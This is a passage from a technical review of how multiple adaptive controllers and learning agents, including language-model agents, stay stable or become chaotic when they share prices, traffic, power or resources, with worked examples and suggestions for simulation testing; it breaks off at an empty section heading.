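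Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that adaptation can be both fast and safe. Their method, L1 adaptive control, separates estimation from action. A predictor runs beside the process and updates its estimates as fast as the computer allows, while a filter removes rapid changes from the control signal. In their basic example, the gap between predicted and actual output is at most 2θmax/√Γ, where θmax is the largest possible value of the unknown parameter and Γ is the adaptation rate. Adapting four times as fast halves this bound. However, the controller cannot compensate for anything faster than the filter lets through, and the designer has to know θmax in advance. The group reports flight tests on a NASA subscale aircraft. These are better evidence than simulation, but they concern a process whose physics engineers know well.

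### Neural controllers that learn in use

Galatolo and Lippi extend the analysis to controllers that learn from data their own actions shape. Changing the controller changes which states the process visits, and these states determine the next update. Galatolo and Lippi assume that if any given controller is held fixed, the process settles into one long-run pattern of states. Learning can then settle only at a controller whose average update over its own pattern is zero. Learning that starts near such a controller converges to it if the average update moves nearby controllers back toward it from every direction and the learning rate is small enough.

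The average has to include the change in the data. In one simulated example, a calculation that treated the data as fixed gave a restoring pull of 0.150 on one weight, while the full calculation gave 0.365, which matched the observed speed of learning. The change in the data helped stability in that case. For another pair of weights, part of its effect worked against stability, though the total pull remained positive. Replaying old logs offline leaves out this change.

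At larger learning rates, the same arithmetic applies as for the voltage controllers. Each update multiplies the error in a weight by 1 minus the learning rate times a number that depends on the data. In the simulations this number was almost exactly 1 for the most sensitive weight, so the limit on the learning rate was 2. At 1.85 the weights overshot and settled. Between 2.00 and about 2.19 they kept swinging, but the process moved by no more than about 0.08, roughly the size of its ordinary random scatter. Someone watching only the shared variable would probably miss that the learning loop was unstable in this range. Above 2.19, the process swung across its whole range.

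In another simulation, Galatolo and Lippi trained a controller beside a strong fixed one that kept deviations small. They then weakened the fixed controller and froze the learned one. Small deviations grew by about 26% per step, and the process moved from its target to two other resting points, one on each side. Increasing the random noise alone did not cause this split. Once learning resumed, the process returned to the target. The split did not occur when they trained the controller beside the weak fixed one from the start. So a system trained while another controller did most of the stabilizing needs to be checked again if that controller is later retuned or removed.

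The proofs cover a controller whose output weights change while the rest of the network stays fixed. A small network also converged in simulation with all 25 of its weights adapting, but the proofs don't cover that case. The theory averages each update over the whole distribution of states, which the simulations approximated with up to 100,000 copies of the process sharing one controller, whereas a deployed controller usually learns from a single history. The theory also assumes that the states settle into one distribution whenever the controller's weights are held fixed, and this assumption fails if other systems acting on the same variable are learning.

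### A stability budget for agents

An agent built on a language model can change more than its parameters. It can switch tools, rearrange its workflow or revise its goal, and each step may add delay. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, dated March 2026, treats all of these as drawing on one "stability budget". The system is stable if

γ > Lθ·ρ + Ld·η + β·τ + ln(νσ)/Tσ + ln(νc)/Tc.

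On the left, γ is the rate at which the system returns to rest with everything except the process and the agent's memory held fixed. The first two terms on the right are the speeds at which parameters (ρ) and goals (η) change, each multiplied by the system's sensitivity to that change. The third is the largest total delay, τ, multiplied by a sensitivity β. The last two cover switching between control strategies and between workflows. A switch can multiply the deviation, suitably measured, by up to ν, and T is the average time between switches.

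Two simulated runs show how the budget works. Neither has a changing goal, and a single term covers both kinds of switching.

| Item | Run that settled | Run that diverged | What an operator can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 | Yes, on a frozen copy |
| Learning | −0.120 | −2.800 | Speed of change, but not sensitivity |
| Delay | −0.075 | −0.500 | Delay, but not sensitivity |
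| Switching | −0.197 | −1.971 | Frequency, but not the worst jump |
| Margin | +0.217 | −4.662 | |

The first run switched every 4 seconds. If it switched every 2 seconds, its margin would fall to 0.02, and any faster learning would eliminate it. A simple rule can keep switches at least 4 seconds apart. The agent changes strategy only when a score has moved from +0.5 to −0.5 or back, and the score can change by at most 0.25 per second.

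The simulations give the condition less support than the paper suggests. The learned parameter does not appear in the printed equation for the process, so learning cannot have caused the divergence. Without the learning term, the second run's margin is still −1.86. The recovery rate of 0.609 is also doubtful because it omits a delayed feedback term that is part of the process. With this term included, the slower of the two strategies recovers at a rate of only about 0.10 even at zero delay, and the first run's margin becomes −0.29. That run settled anyway, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. For the same reason, a negative margin does not predict divergence, although the paper calls the margin's sign a reliable leading indicator of instability.

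According to the paper, the sensitivities are hard to bound for language models. An operator can read switching times, delays and update dates from logs, but finding Lθ requires a model of how each change in the agent's rule affects the process. For an agent that writes its own workflows, the list of configurations to test is open-ended. With rough numbers, an operator can still use the budget to identify which change reduces the margin most, but not to show that the system is safe. The theorem covers only a single agent. If separate agents control the learning, the switching and the delays, none of them can verify the condition alone.

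## Checking several systems that learn at the same time

When several systems learn from the same prices or loads, each update changes the data that all of them learn from next. A learning rate that is safe for each system alone can therefore be too high for the group, just as a gain of 0.3 is safe for one voltage controller but too high for seven.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A navigation service that predicts a long delay on a bridge sends its drivers elsewhere, which shortens the delay. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the prediction changes the outcome. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) extends the idea to n predictors of the same outcome. Each has an influence λ, the amount by which the outcome falls when its prediction rises by one unit. (This λ is unrelated to the relative gain.) The total influence L is the sum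 of these λ. In every round, each predictor observes the outcome, which all the predictions influenced, and adjusts its model at a learning rate η to reduce its squared error.

Piliouras and Yu proved that the systems settle if their learning rates are not too unequal and are all small enough, given how strongly each system influences the data. Each model is then the best one for the data that all the models together produce. The theorem shows that a small enough rate exists but gives no formula for it.

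They also proved that for any fixed learning rate, the group can become chaotic once L passes some threshold. Chaos here means that cycles of every length exist, and that infinitely many starting points have paths that repeatedly come close together and move apart. The proof covers models with two input features and one common learning rate. A single predictor can cause the chaos if its influence is large enough.

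A simplified version shows where such limits come from. Piliouras and Yu's predictors multiply their weights by exponential factors, but here each predictor takes plain gradient steps on a single number. Suppose the delay on the bridge is 19 minutes when nobody forecasts it, and n services each predict a delay p. The actual delay is

y = 19 − λ·(p₁ + … + pₙ).

The gradient of the squared error (p − y)² is 2(p − y), so each service updates its prediction by

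p(t+1) = p(t) − 2η·(p(t) − y(t)).

If all the services predict the same number, each round multiplies its distance from the resting value by 1 − 2η(1 + L). This lies between −1 and 1 only if

η(1 + L) < 1.

If the services start with different predictions, the differences between them shrink by a fraction 2η per round, so only the shared part of the error can grow. A service that retrains fully on the latest round predicts the last observed delay for the next round. This corresponds to η = 0.5, and the condition becomes L < 1. The table uses λ = 0.3.

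| Services (n) | Total influence (L) | Multiplier with η = 0.1 | Multiplier with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.56 | −1.2 |
| 29 | 8.7 | −0.94 | −8.7 |
| 31 | 9.3 | −1.06 | −9.3 |

With small steps, the group is stable with 29 services and unstable with 31. With full retraining, it is stable with at most three. Three services are at rest when they all predict a delay of 10 minutes. If they all predict 14 minutes instead, the delay is 6.4 minutes, so they predict 6.4 next, and the delay becomes 13.2. These swings slowly die out, but a fourth service would make them grow.

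The limit for full retraining is more worrying because it is easy to imagine a bridge with an L of 1, where the delay falls by one minute when every service predicts one minute more. An L of 9 is hard to imagine. Retraining on the average of the last m rounds raises the limit from L < 1 to L < m. With four rounds of data, 13 services would be stable instead of three.

Piliouras and Yu's own algorithm behaves similarly near its resting point. In their simulation, each model divides its weight between two features, and the resting weight on the first is 0.7. Their formula gives a multiplier of 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so with η = 0.05 the resting point is stable up to an L of about 8.5, but they simulated L = 14. The weight starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, 0.965, 0.340 and 0.991. After nine rounds, a tiny difference in the starting weight has grown about 12-fold. The chaos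 persisted when the predictors estimated the gradient from small samples.

### When more systems means more influence

Piliouras and Yu conclude that in some settings chaos becomes inevitable as the number of predictors grows, however cautious each one is. Their conclusion holds only if total influence grows with the number of predictors. Piliouras and Yu interpret λ as a hedge fund's capital, so a new fund that brings new money raises L. If new funds only divide a fixed market, each λ shrinks as n grows and L stays the same.

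On the bridge, a service's influence depends on how many drivers follow it. If a fifth service takes its drivers from the other four, L does not change, but if it attracts drivers who used to ignore forecasts, L rises even though the amount of traffic is the same. A single service that has all the drivers and an L of 1.2 is also unstable with full retraining. An operator should therefore measure what share of the traffic, capital or load responds to any system's output, rather than rely on the number of systems.

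The sign of the influence matters even more. In the model, a higher prediction lowers the outcome, but a fund that expects a higher price usually buys, which pushes the price up. When the influence is positive, the simplified multiplier becomes 1 − 2η(1 − L), which exceeds one whenever L does. At L = 1.5 and η = 0.1, the error grows by 10% per round. A smaller learning rate only slows this growth, so the first theorem's remedy fails for self-fulfilling predictions when L is above one. The two sellers of the book on fly genetics had the same problem, even though their pricing rules were fixed.

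Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) also linked chaos to large numbers of players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They gave players random payoffs and let them learn from experience. As the number of players grew, the range of settings in which learning always reached a single resting point shrank to nothing. However, every player's payoff depended on every other player's choice, and the payoffs had none of the structure of a real queue or market. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a short test can also mistake a system that will settle for a chaotic one.

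Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, found that whether learning settles can depend more on which learners affect each other than on how many learners there are. They studied Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth and choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(estimate/T). The exploration rate T sets how often a learner tries actions that look worse. Learning converges to a single resting point if each learner's T exceeds δ times its number of neighbours, where δ is the most a learner's payoff can change when one neighbour switches actions.

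Suppose δ is 0.1. In a ring, where each learner has two neighbours, T = 0.21 is enough for stability whether there are five learners or 5,000. If 30 learners all affect each other, the condition requires T to exceed 2.9. At that level, a learner is only about 1.4 times as likely to choose an action worth 1 more than the alternative, so the group is stable largely because it has almost stopped responding to payoffs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a lower T may also work.

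A ring is a reasonable model of controllers along a power line, where each mainly affects the next. Systems that respond to a common price all affect one another, so the ring's advantage disappears. But if sellers divide a fixed market, δ may fall as their number rises, which would keep the required T roughly constant.

### Correct averages with rising costs

Drivers who learn which of two roads is quicker form a similar loop. In *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), each driver becomes more likely to take whichever road was quicker. As traffic increased, the split between the roads stopped settling and began to alternate between two values, then followed longer cycles, and finally became chaotic.

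Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, give the update formula. If x is the share of drivers on the first road and b is its equilibrium share, then

x(t+1) = x(t) / (x(t) + (1 − x(t))·exp(a·(x(t) − b))).

This is the formula behind Piliouras and Yu's simulation, so the sequence 0.2, 0.998, 0.838 and so on also describes traffic with a = 15 and b = 0.7. Here a is the learning speed multiplied by the amount of traffic, so doubling the traffic doubles a even if no driver learns faster. The equilibrium is stable only while a·b(1 − b) is below 2, which means a < 9.5 when b = 0.7. A road network that is stable on quiet days can therefore become unstable on a busy one without any change to the software.

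Average traffic does not reveal the instability. The formula changes the logarithm of x/(1 − x) by −a(x − b) in each round, and that logarithm stays within bounds, so the deviations from b must cancel out over time. The nine shares in the sequence average 0.687, close to the equilibrium of 0.7. But if each road's delay is proportional to its traffic, total delay increases with the square of the deviation, so the increases do not cancel out. Total delay in those nine rounds averages 46% more than at equilibrium. With two identical roads, the worst case is that everyone takes the same road each round, which doubles the total delay.

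Bielawski and colleagues proved that such chaos can also arise when drivers learn at different speeds and start with different habits. The population's average still converges to equilibrium, though an individual's may not. Their formula implies that the stability limit applies to the average of a·x(1 − x) over the population. For example, if 80% of drivers have a = 5 and the rest have a = 50, the average a is 14. If all of them split their trips 70 to 30, the network is unstable, although it would be stable if everyone had a = 5. In their simulations, chaos sometimes led to shorter travel times than a regular cycle.

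Learning rates that shrink towards zero avoid these problems, but the learners eventually stop adapting. Another option is to make the learners forget past rounds. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) studies this in games with two resources. In the extreme case, drivers remember only the last round. A higher share today then always means a lower share tomorrow, so the share can only settle or end up alternating between two values. However, the alternation starts at a lower value of a. With two identical roads, it begins at a = 4 instead of 8.

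### Software that bids for advertisements

Advertisers often use software to bid for ad slots. An advertiser might ask for as many purchases as possible while spending no more than $2 on advertising per purchase. The software bids its estimate of each slot's value multiplied by a factor, which it raises while spending is within the target and lowers when spending is too high. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of such bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

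Two bidders' factors always settled if they stayed within bounds, though not always at the same value. In one example, both bidders could stay at a factor of 2, but the slightest difference between them left one at 2 and the other at 1.

With three bidders, the factors can cycle. Suppose the bidders form a ring in which each one's bids set the price the next one pays. If bidder 1 raises its factor, bidder 2 pays more and lowers its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its factor, so bidder 1 pays more and lowers its factor again. With any odd number of bidders, the original increase returns as a decrease, while with an even number it returns as an increase and reinforces itself. In simulation, four bidders settled into one of two states, with every other bidder's factor high, while five cycled. Nine bidders in three linked rings produced a pattern that never exactly repeated.

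Advertisers might not notice any of this, because each target holds on average if the factors stay within bounds, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the running time. The auction rules also affect whether the market settles. One simulated market that otherwise never settled did so when the winner paid about 85% of the second price plus 15% of its own bid. Pure first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, always settled, but this way of scaling bids may not be the best strategy there.

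Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that bidding of this kind can be chaotic. When bidders adjust in discrete steps, chaos can arise with only two bidders and two items if the learning rate is high. They also built markets in which bidders adjust continuously and the bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaos. These markets need carefully chosen items and reserve prices, so they are weak evidence of how common chaos is in real auctions. But they show that slower learning does not always prevent it.

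Slow learning is stable in Piliouras and Yu's model because each small update lowers the value of a single function of all the models. No such function exists in general for bidders who raise each other's prices, and slowing them all down equally only makes a cycle take longer.

### Learners that cannot find or keep a resting point

Q-learning's cycles have a precise cause in some games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates a 2005 theorem by Zinkevich and colleagues about games with two states in which two agents take turns. In these games, the only equilibrium with fixed rules requires an agent to mix its actions in certain proportions. An agent will mix only if both actions are worth the same to it, so its estimates are equal and don't show the right proportions. Two games can even have identical values but different equilibria, so an algorithm that derives its rule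 from the values alone cannot solve both. Repeatedly recalculating the values can end in a cycle of rules.

*Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) tested several algorithms on a game of this type in which the correct probability was 2/3. All of them converged, but only two reached the right answer. Both belong to a family of methods that compare past results with what other choices would have earned. A group of systems whose behavior has stopped changing may therefore still have settled on the wrong answer.

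Changing how much the agents explore can also abruptly change a group's behavior. In an invented example, two trading agents choose between venues X and Y. They trade only if they choose the same venue, and a trade is worth 1 at X and 1.5 at Y. Hussain and colleagues' formula for the resting point of Q-learners gives the following results:

| Exploration rate (T) | Share of choices for X, starting from X | Share of choices for X, starting from Y |
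|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | over 90% | 1% |
| 0.35 | 88% | 1% |
| 0.37 | 2% | 2% |

Raising T from 0.35 to 0.37 makes the resting point near X disappear, so both agents move to Y. Returning T to 0.35 doesn't bring them back, because the resting point near Y still exists. The agents gain from this particular move, but venue X loses almost all their trade after a tiny change in T.

### Adaptive controllers that come with a proof

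Control engineers have proved that separate adaptive controllers can be stable together without a central computer, as long as their effects on one another are restricted.

Methods for checking several learning systems at once usually require the systems to be weakly coupled. The power network that O'Keeffe and colleagues studied did not meet this condition, so they designed controllers that exchange estimates with their neighbours. The design also lets operators connect or disconnect units without stopping the network for a new analysis.

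Restricting the structure of the coupling can also help ensure stability. Suppose deviation x pushes deviation y up with strength c, and y pushes x down with the same strength. The first effect changes their combined size, x² + y², at a rate of 2cxy and the second at a rate of −2cxy, so the coupling adds nothing however strong it is. Something similar happens between learners in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hussain and colleagues proved that if every pair in a network plays such a game, any exploration rate above zero is enough for convergence. These results hold for continuous adjustment, and large steps can still overshoot.

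Tyukin and van Leeuwen, in *Decentralized adaptation in interconnected uncertain systems with nonlinear parametrization*, allow the coupling between two systems to be unknown, and neither controller reads the other system's state. Their conditions for both systems to reach their goals use each system's gain, much as the small-gain condition does. The systems may respond nonlinearly to the unknown parameters, but the response must always move in a known direction as the parameters change.

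Competing firms lack most of what these proofs need.

| What the proofs need | In a power network with one owner | Between competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Known effect of each controller's action | Comes from the hardware's design | Depends on how rivals respond |
| Unknown parameters that stay constant | Roughly true of cables and converters | False, because rivals' rules are among the unknowns and keep changing |
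| An upper limit on the coupling | The owner can measure it | Each firm knows only its own part |
| Goals that all can reach at once | Each unit holds its own voltage | Two sellers may each want 60% of the customers |
| An update rule that suits the proof | The owner chooses it | Each firm chooses its own and can change it |
| Neighbours' estimates, if coupling is strong | A data link | Rivals would have to share confidential information |

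The second row is the most serious obstacle. O'Keeffe and colleagues' proof assumes that the unknown parameters are constant, so learning can eventually finish. A pricing agent can never finish learning its rival's behaviour while the rival is learning about it. A market operator could perhaps supply some of the other items, such as limits on coupling, by making them conditions of access.

### Learners with deliberately different speeds

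If one system learns much more slowly than another, it stays almost constant while the faster one adapts. The analyst can then check them one at a time, first the fast learner with the slow one frozen, then the slow learner with the fast one's response included.

Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, analysed two learners that each adjust one number, x₁ or x₂, in small steps to reduce their own costs. Close to a resting point,

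rate of change of x₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂
rate of change of x₂ = τ·(c·x₁ + d·x₂),

where τ is the second learner's speed relative to the first. The pair is stable if a + τd is negative and ad − bc is positive.

At a Nash equilibrium, where neither learner can do better by changing only its own number, a and d are normally negative, so τ doesn't affect stability. For example, if a and d are −1, the pair is stable at any ratio of speeds when b and c are 0.5, and unstable at any ratio when b and c are 1.2. A very fast second learner keeps x₂ at −(c/d)·x₁, which gives the first learner a rate of a − bc/d. This rate is −0.75 in the stable case and +0.44 in the unstable one. The calculation is the same as for a control loop whose neighbour is closed, so two sellers who have measured their relative gain already have most of what they need to check stability.

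Learning speeds do matter if one learner is resting at a point that isn't its own best choice. For example, when a = −1, d = 0.5 and bc = −1, the second learner would drift away if left alone, but the first one's reactions hold it in place. The pair is stable until the second learns more than twice as fast as the first. An update that speeds up one system's learning can therefore destabilize a group that had long been stable. Chasnov also shows that when each learner adjusts several numbers, even a Nash equilibrium can gain or lose stability as the ratio of learning speeds changes.

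In larger groups with a common outcome, slowing down some members helps even if the others stay fast. With unequal learning rates, the bridge forecasts are stable exactly when every η is below 1 and the sum of λη/(1 − η) over all services is also below 1. With λ = 0.3, a service that retrains fully adds 0.3 to this sum, and one with η = 0.1 adds 0.033. A group with two of the fast services can therefore include up to 11 of the slow ones and remain stable, while a group of only slow services can have up to 29. Two services with λ = 0.6 are unstable if both retrain fully, but stable if one of them switches to η = 0.1. Slowing both would reduce the sum further, so the benefit comes from slower learning and not from the difference in rates.

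Having the services retrain one at a time has a stronger effect. If each service retrains on data gathered after the previous one's update, the group in this simplified model settles for any number of services, as long as each λ is below 1. Every update then lowers the common function used in Piliouras and Yu's proof. No service has to learn more slowly, but someone has to keep the order, and each service has to wait for fresh data.

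Differences in learning speed can also change the outcome a group reaches. In Chasnov's experiments with people and machines, a difference in speed led to leader-follower dynamics, in which one side in effect moves first and the other responds. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of selfish learners with varied learning rates reached stable and nearly optimal cooperation. The variation preserved diverse strategies long enough for reciprocity to take hold, but could not create reciprocity where none existed. Such cooperation would be welcome among systems that share a power line, but among sellers it could mean high prices. A supervisor who wants staggered speeds for stability should therefore also watch prices.

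## Testing the group in simulation before release

The calculations so far require known values for each system's gain, delay and learning rate. Nobody knows these values for an agent built on a language model or for a large trained controller. An operator can instead run copies of the real systems together in a simulation of the shared environment, disturb it, and see whether the disturbance dies away.

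### A test of the voltage line

Suppose each voltage controller again removes 30% of the deviation, using readings that are one step old. The tester puts two copies on a simulated line, adds 10 volts and records the swings. The swings shrink to about 0.77 of their previous size at each step. With three copies the factor is 0.95. With four it is 1.10, which means the swings grow. The largest stable group has three controllers, as the formula for old data predicts. The same procedure applies to systems that have no formula.

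The tester should record the factor by which the swings shrink or grow each step, as well as whether the group settled. A group of three controllers settles, but its swings take 13 steps to halve, and they would grow if retraining raised the fraction of the error each controller corrects from 0.30 to 0.34. Growing swings do no damage in a simulation, so the tester can keep adding copies until the group no longer settles.

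| What to vary | Settings for the voltage line | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 1 to 10 | The largest stable group |
| Gain | k from 0.1 to 0.5 | How much retraining the group can tolerate |
| Age of data | 0 to 3 steps | How much a slow meter costs |
| Update timing | Together, in turn, at random | Whether the order of updates matters |
| Mix of models | One model, several models | Whether shared habits cause the swings |
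| Size of disturbance | 5, 10 and 25 volts | Whether a large shock upsets learning |

The copies should learn during the test as they would in use. The tester then repeats the run with learning switched off, and if the swings disappear, learning caused them.

When agents act partly at random, their ordinary variation makes the effect of a disturbance harder to see. Testers can remove this variation by running each case twice with the same random numbers, once with the disturbance and once without, and subtracting one run from the other. Kohli (2026) compared simulated markets this way in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. Commercial language models often don't repeat their outputs exactly, so testers who use them have to average over many runs.

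The number of runs also limits what a clean result can prove. If a group settles in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, since a group that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure.

### A shared reserve that empties above a threshold

*Draining the Energy Commons*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), is a good model for a threshold test. Four copies of one language model each managed a household's electricity. Each household was 2.75 kWh short in every round, so together they needed 11 kWh per round from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh. With S kWh stored, the reserve refills by r·S·(1 − S/60) kWh per round. It started half full, the level at which it refills fastest. The researchers varied only r, which changed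 the ratio of demand to the fastest refill.

The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. They did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve, and the agents could not communicate. They tested three models, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model in each condition.

| Demand divided by fastest refill | Fastest refill (kWh per round) | Average shortfall below half full | Round when the average reserve fell below half full |
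|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | Never |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 to 0.5% | Never |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 13% to 36% | 8 to 12 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 39% to 58% | 5 to 7 |

All three models crossed from safe to unsafe between the same two settings, which makes the result convincing. The agents could have avoided the depletion. At a ratio of 1.2, the households were 1.83 kWh per round short of a sustainable level, and each could have covered its share by cutting about 0.46 kWh from a night-time demand of 10 kWh.

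The length of the runs mattered. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve first ran empty between rounds 14 and 20 on average, depending on the model. Households then had to take energy from the grid, and they took more than 93% of it in the second half of the run, so a 12-round test would have missed nearly all the damage. The refill equation explains why the collapse comes late. Once the reserve is below half full, each loss slows the refill, so the losses grow even if the draw stays constant. If households drew 11 kWh every round, the reserve would lose 1.8 kWh in the first round and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, and it would be empty in the tenth.

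Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also repeated the test with a faster refill and higher demand, keeping the ratio between them at 1.2. The reserve ran down again, so slow recovery alone cannot explain the failure. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help GPT or Grok, so an operator cannot assume that results for one model at one effort setting will hold for another. The groups drained the resource instead of oscillating. Each group had four copies of the same model, so the experiment did not test mixed groups.

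### Competing for limited capacity

A result such as "the group overloaded the resource in 60% of rounds" means little without a comparison, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve C of them at a time. In each round, each model read the number of users in recent rounds as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. A program turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent tended either to follow that prediction or to oppose it, and a weighted coin toss decided whether it tried to use the resource.

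Johnson compared five kinds of group:

- identical agents without learning
- identical agents that learned how far to trust the prediction
- different models without learning
- different models with learning
- different models that learned and also formed groups with similar agents

The last three kinds of group each ran 20 times for 500 rounds at every capacity, and Johnson calculated the results for the first two. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the simplest group overloaded it least often and the identical learners most often. When it could serve more than about half, the group of different models with learning did best and almost never overloaded it. The crossover stayed near one half in groups of 11 and 15 agents.

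Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents are beneficial only when capacity is plentiful. But the simplest group had a large advantage because Johnson gave each of its agents the right probability of trying, C/7, which agents rarely know in practice. The table compares the overload rate of a group that uses C/7 with that of seven agents who each toss a fair coin.

| Capacity (C) | Overload if each agent tries with probability C/7 | Overload if each agent tosses a fair coin |
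|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

Agents that decide by flipping a fair coin show the same crossover, between capacities of 3 and 4. They also come close to Johnson's measurement that the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds at a capacity of 1. That group's demand stayed at about three or four users even when capacity was higher. Much of the crossover may therefore come from agents trying to use the resource about half the time whatever the capacity, rather than from harm caused by their intelligence. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to install identical cheap software, but this works only if someone gives the software both numbers.

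*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 experiments with a total of 154 commercial language-model agents, in groups of three or four. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, even though the agents knew both numbers. If each agent had tried to use the resource with probability one half, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

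Similar reasoning may make agents act together, as Mori and Johnson suggest, but the larger models also requested the resource too often. They overloaded it in more than two thirds of rounds. Each overload takes at least three requests, so if average demand had matched the capacity of two, overloads could have occurred in at most two thirds of rounds. Mori and Johnson warn that prompts and other settings differed between the runs, so the gap between large and small models may not be due to size alone. A one-line description of the agent's personality made a far bigger difference. With three agents and a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

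They also found a failure that an overload alarm would miss. About a quarter of the agents requested the resource so rarely that their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds, and three agents never got it in 100 rounds. So a test should record each system's longest wait as well as the total load. It should also record whether high demand tends to follow low demand in the previous round, which is a sign of oscillation. Mori and Johnson used the correlation between consecutive rounds as one measure of stability, whereas Johnson's main results are overload rates and individual success rates.

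### Groups that settle on a bad outcome

A group can pass a test for oscillation even if it has settled into harmful behavior. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives a small example with two households. Both want to start a 5 kW appliance at the same time and run it for ten hours. Electricity costs $5 per kWh for the first 5 kW of total demand, but the average price rises to $10 per kWh when both appliances run at once. Each hour that a household moves its start time costs it $30 in inconvenience.

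If both households start at their preferred time, each pays $500. A household that starts an hour later pays $475 for electricity but bears $30 of inconvenience, which leaves it $5 worse off, so neither moves. If one household moved by the full ten hours, its cost would be $550 and the other's $250. The total would fall from $1,000 to $800, and if they took turns, each would average $400 a day. Perera and colleagues also trained selfish learners on a larger scheduling problem. With six households, the highest cost the learners reached was more than double the highest under central planning.

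The benchmark matters because measuring the group alone cannot show that a better arrangement exists. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same kind of benchmark, calculating what one planner could achieve with the same reserve and actions.

Prices can also settle at the wrong level. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated ten households with solar panels selling electricity to ten others over 100 daily auctions. Sellers could always sell to the grid at 10 cents per kWh and buyers could always buy from it at 20, so any price in between benefits both. The researchers take 15 cents as the equilibrium price.

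Simple learners, which mostly repeated whichever bid had earned the most so far, settled at about 16.5 cents after 40 rounds. Language-model agents never settled, and their price rose steadily from about 14 cents to 18, where sellers gained 8 cents per kWh over the grid's offer and buyers saved only 2. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the rise to the buyers' weak alternative. A buyer who refuses 18 cents pays 20, so it keeps bidding high, and the sellers' agents learn that they can ask for more. The amount traded stayed high throughout, so a check on volume would have missed the price rise.

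The extent of the harm here is debatable. Supply and demand were equal in the simulation and every household had the same alternatives, so standard theory allows any price from 10 to 20 cents, and 15 splits the gains evenly. The upward drift is more worrying than the price level, but it comes from one model with one prompt. The German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software are stronger evidence of harm, because real customers paid those prices. Both outcomes would probably count as successes in a seller's own tests, so a test on behalf of the whole market should record the price relative to cost and who gets the gains.

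### Traders that look harmless alone

Even careful tests of each type of system alone can be misleading. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, by Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), describes three kinds of reinforcement-learning trader trained on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One kind was rewarded for risk-adjusted profit, another for frequent trading, and a third for following recent price trends. The trend followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, but also the shortest.

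These traders could not affect prices, and the researchers trained each kind separately, so the experiment could not show how the traders would affect a market. The results are also preliminary, since they come from one training run for each configuration, and two of the profit-seeking agents learned never to invest.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) works out what would happen if the trades did move prices. In the simplest version, each price change is the sum of random news and a push of size β from traders. Trend followers push in the direction of the last change in one market, and traders who bet against trends push the opposite way in the other. The two markets have the same volatility and trading volume, but when β equals the standard deviation of the news, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and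 1.2 in the second.

The trend follower in this theory sells half its maximum holding after every fall, so its losing streak lasts at most two periods. Its selling also prolongs the fall for everyone else. A tester who looked only at the trader's account would see a brief loss and miss the lasting damage to the market.

A group test therefore needs to record the order of price changes as well as their size. The pattern can take a long run to see. If the push is a tenth as large as the news, counting how often consecutive changes have the same sign takes about 2,700 periods to identify the kind of market with 95% confidence. Other tests might need fewer periods, but none could do it with fewer than about 80.

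Aldridge also finds that when traders can choose whether to follow the trend, either all or none of them end up doing so, depending on how many did at first. Firms that earn money by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers can calm the market. If too many traders follow trends, however, these firms withdraw all at once, and they return only after the number of trend followers has fallen well below the level that drove them out. A test that only adds trend followers would not show this, so the tester should also remove them one step at a time and note where the group recovers.

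### A simulated layer of AI wealth managers

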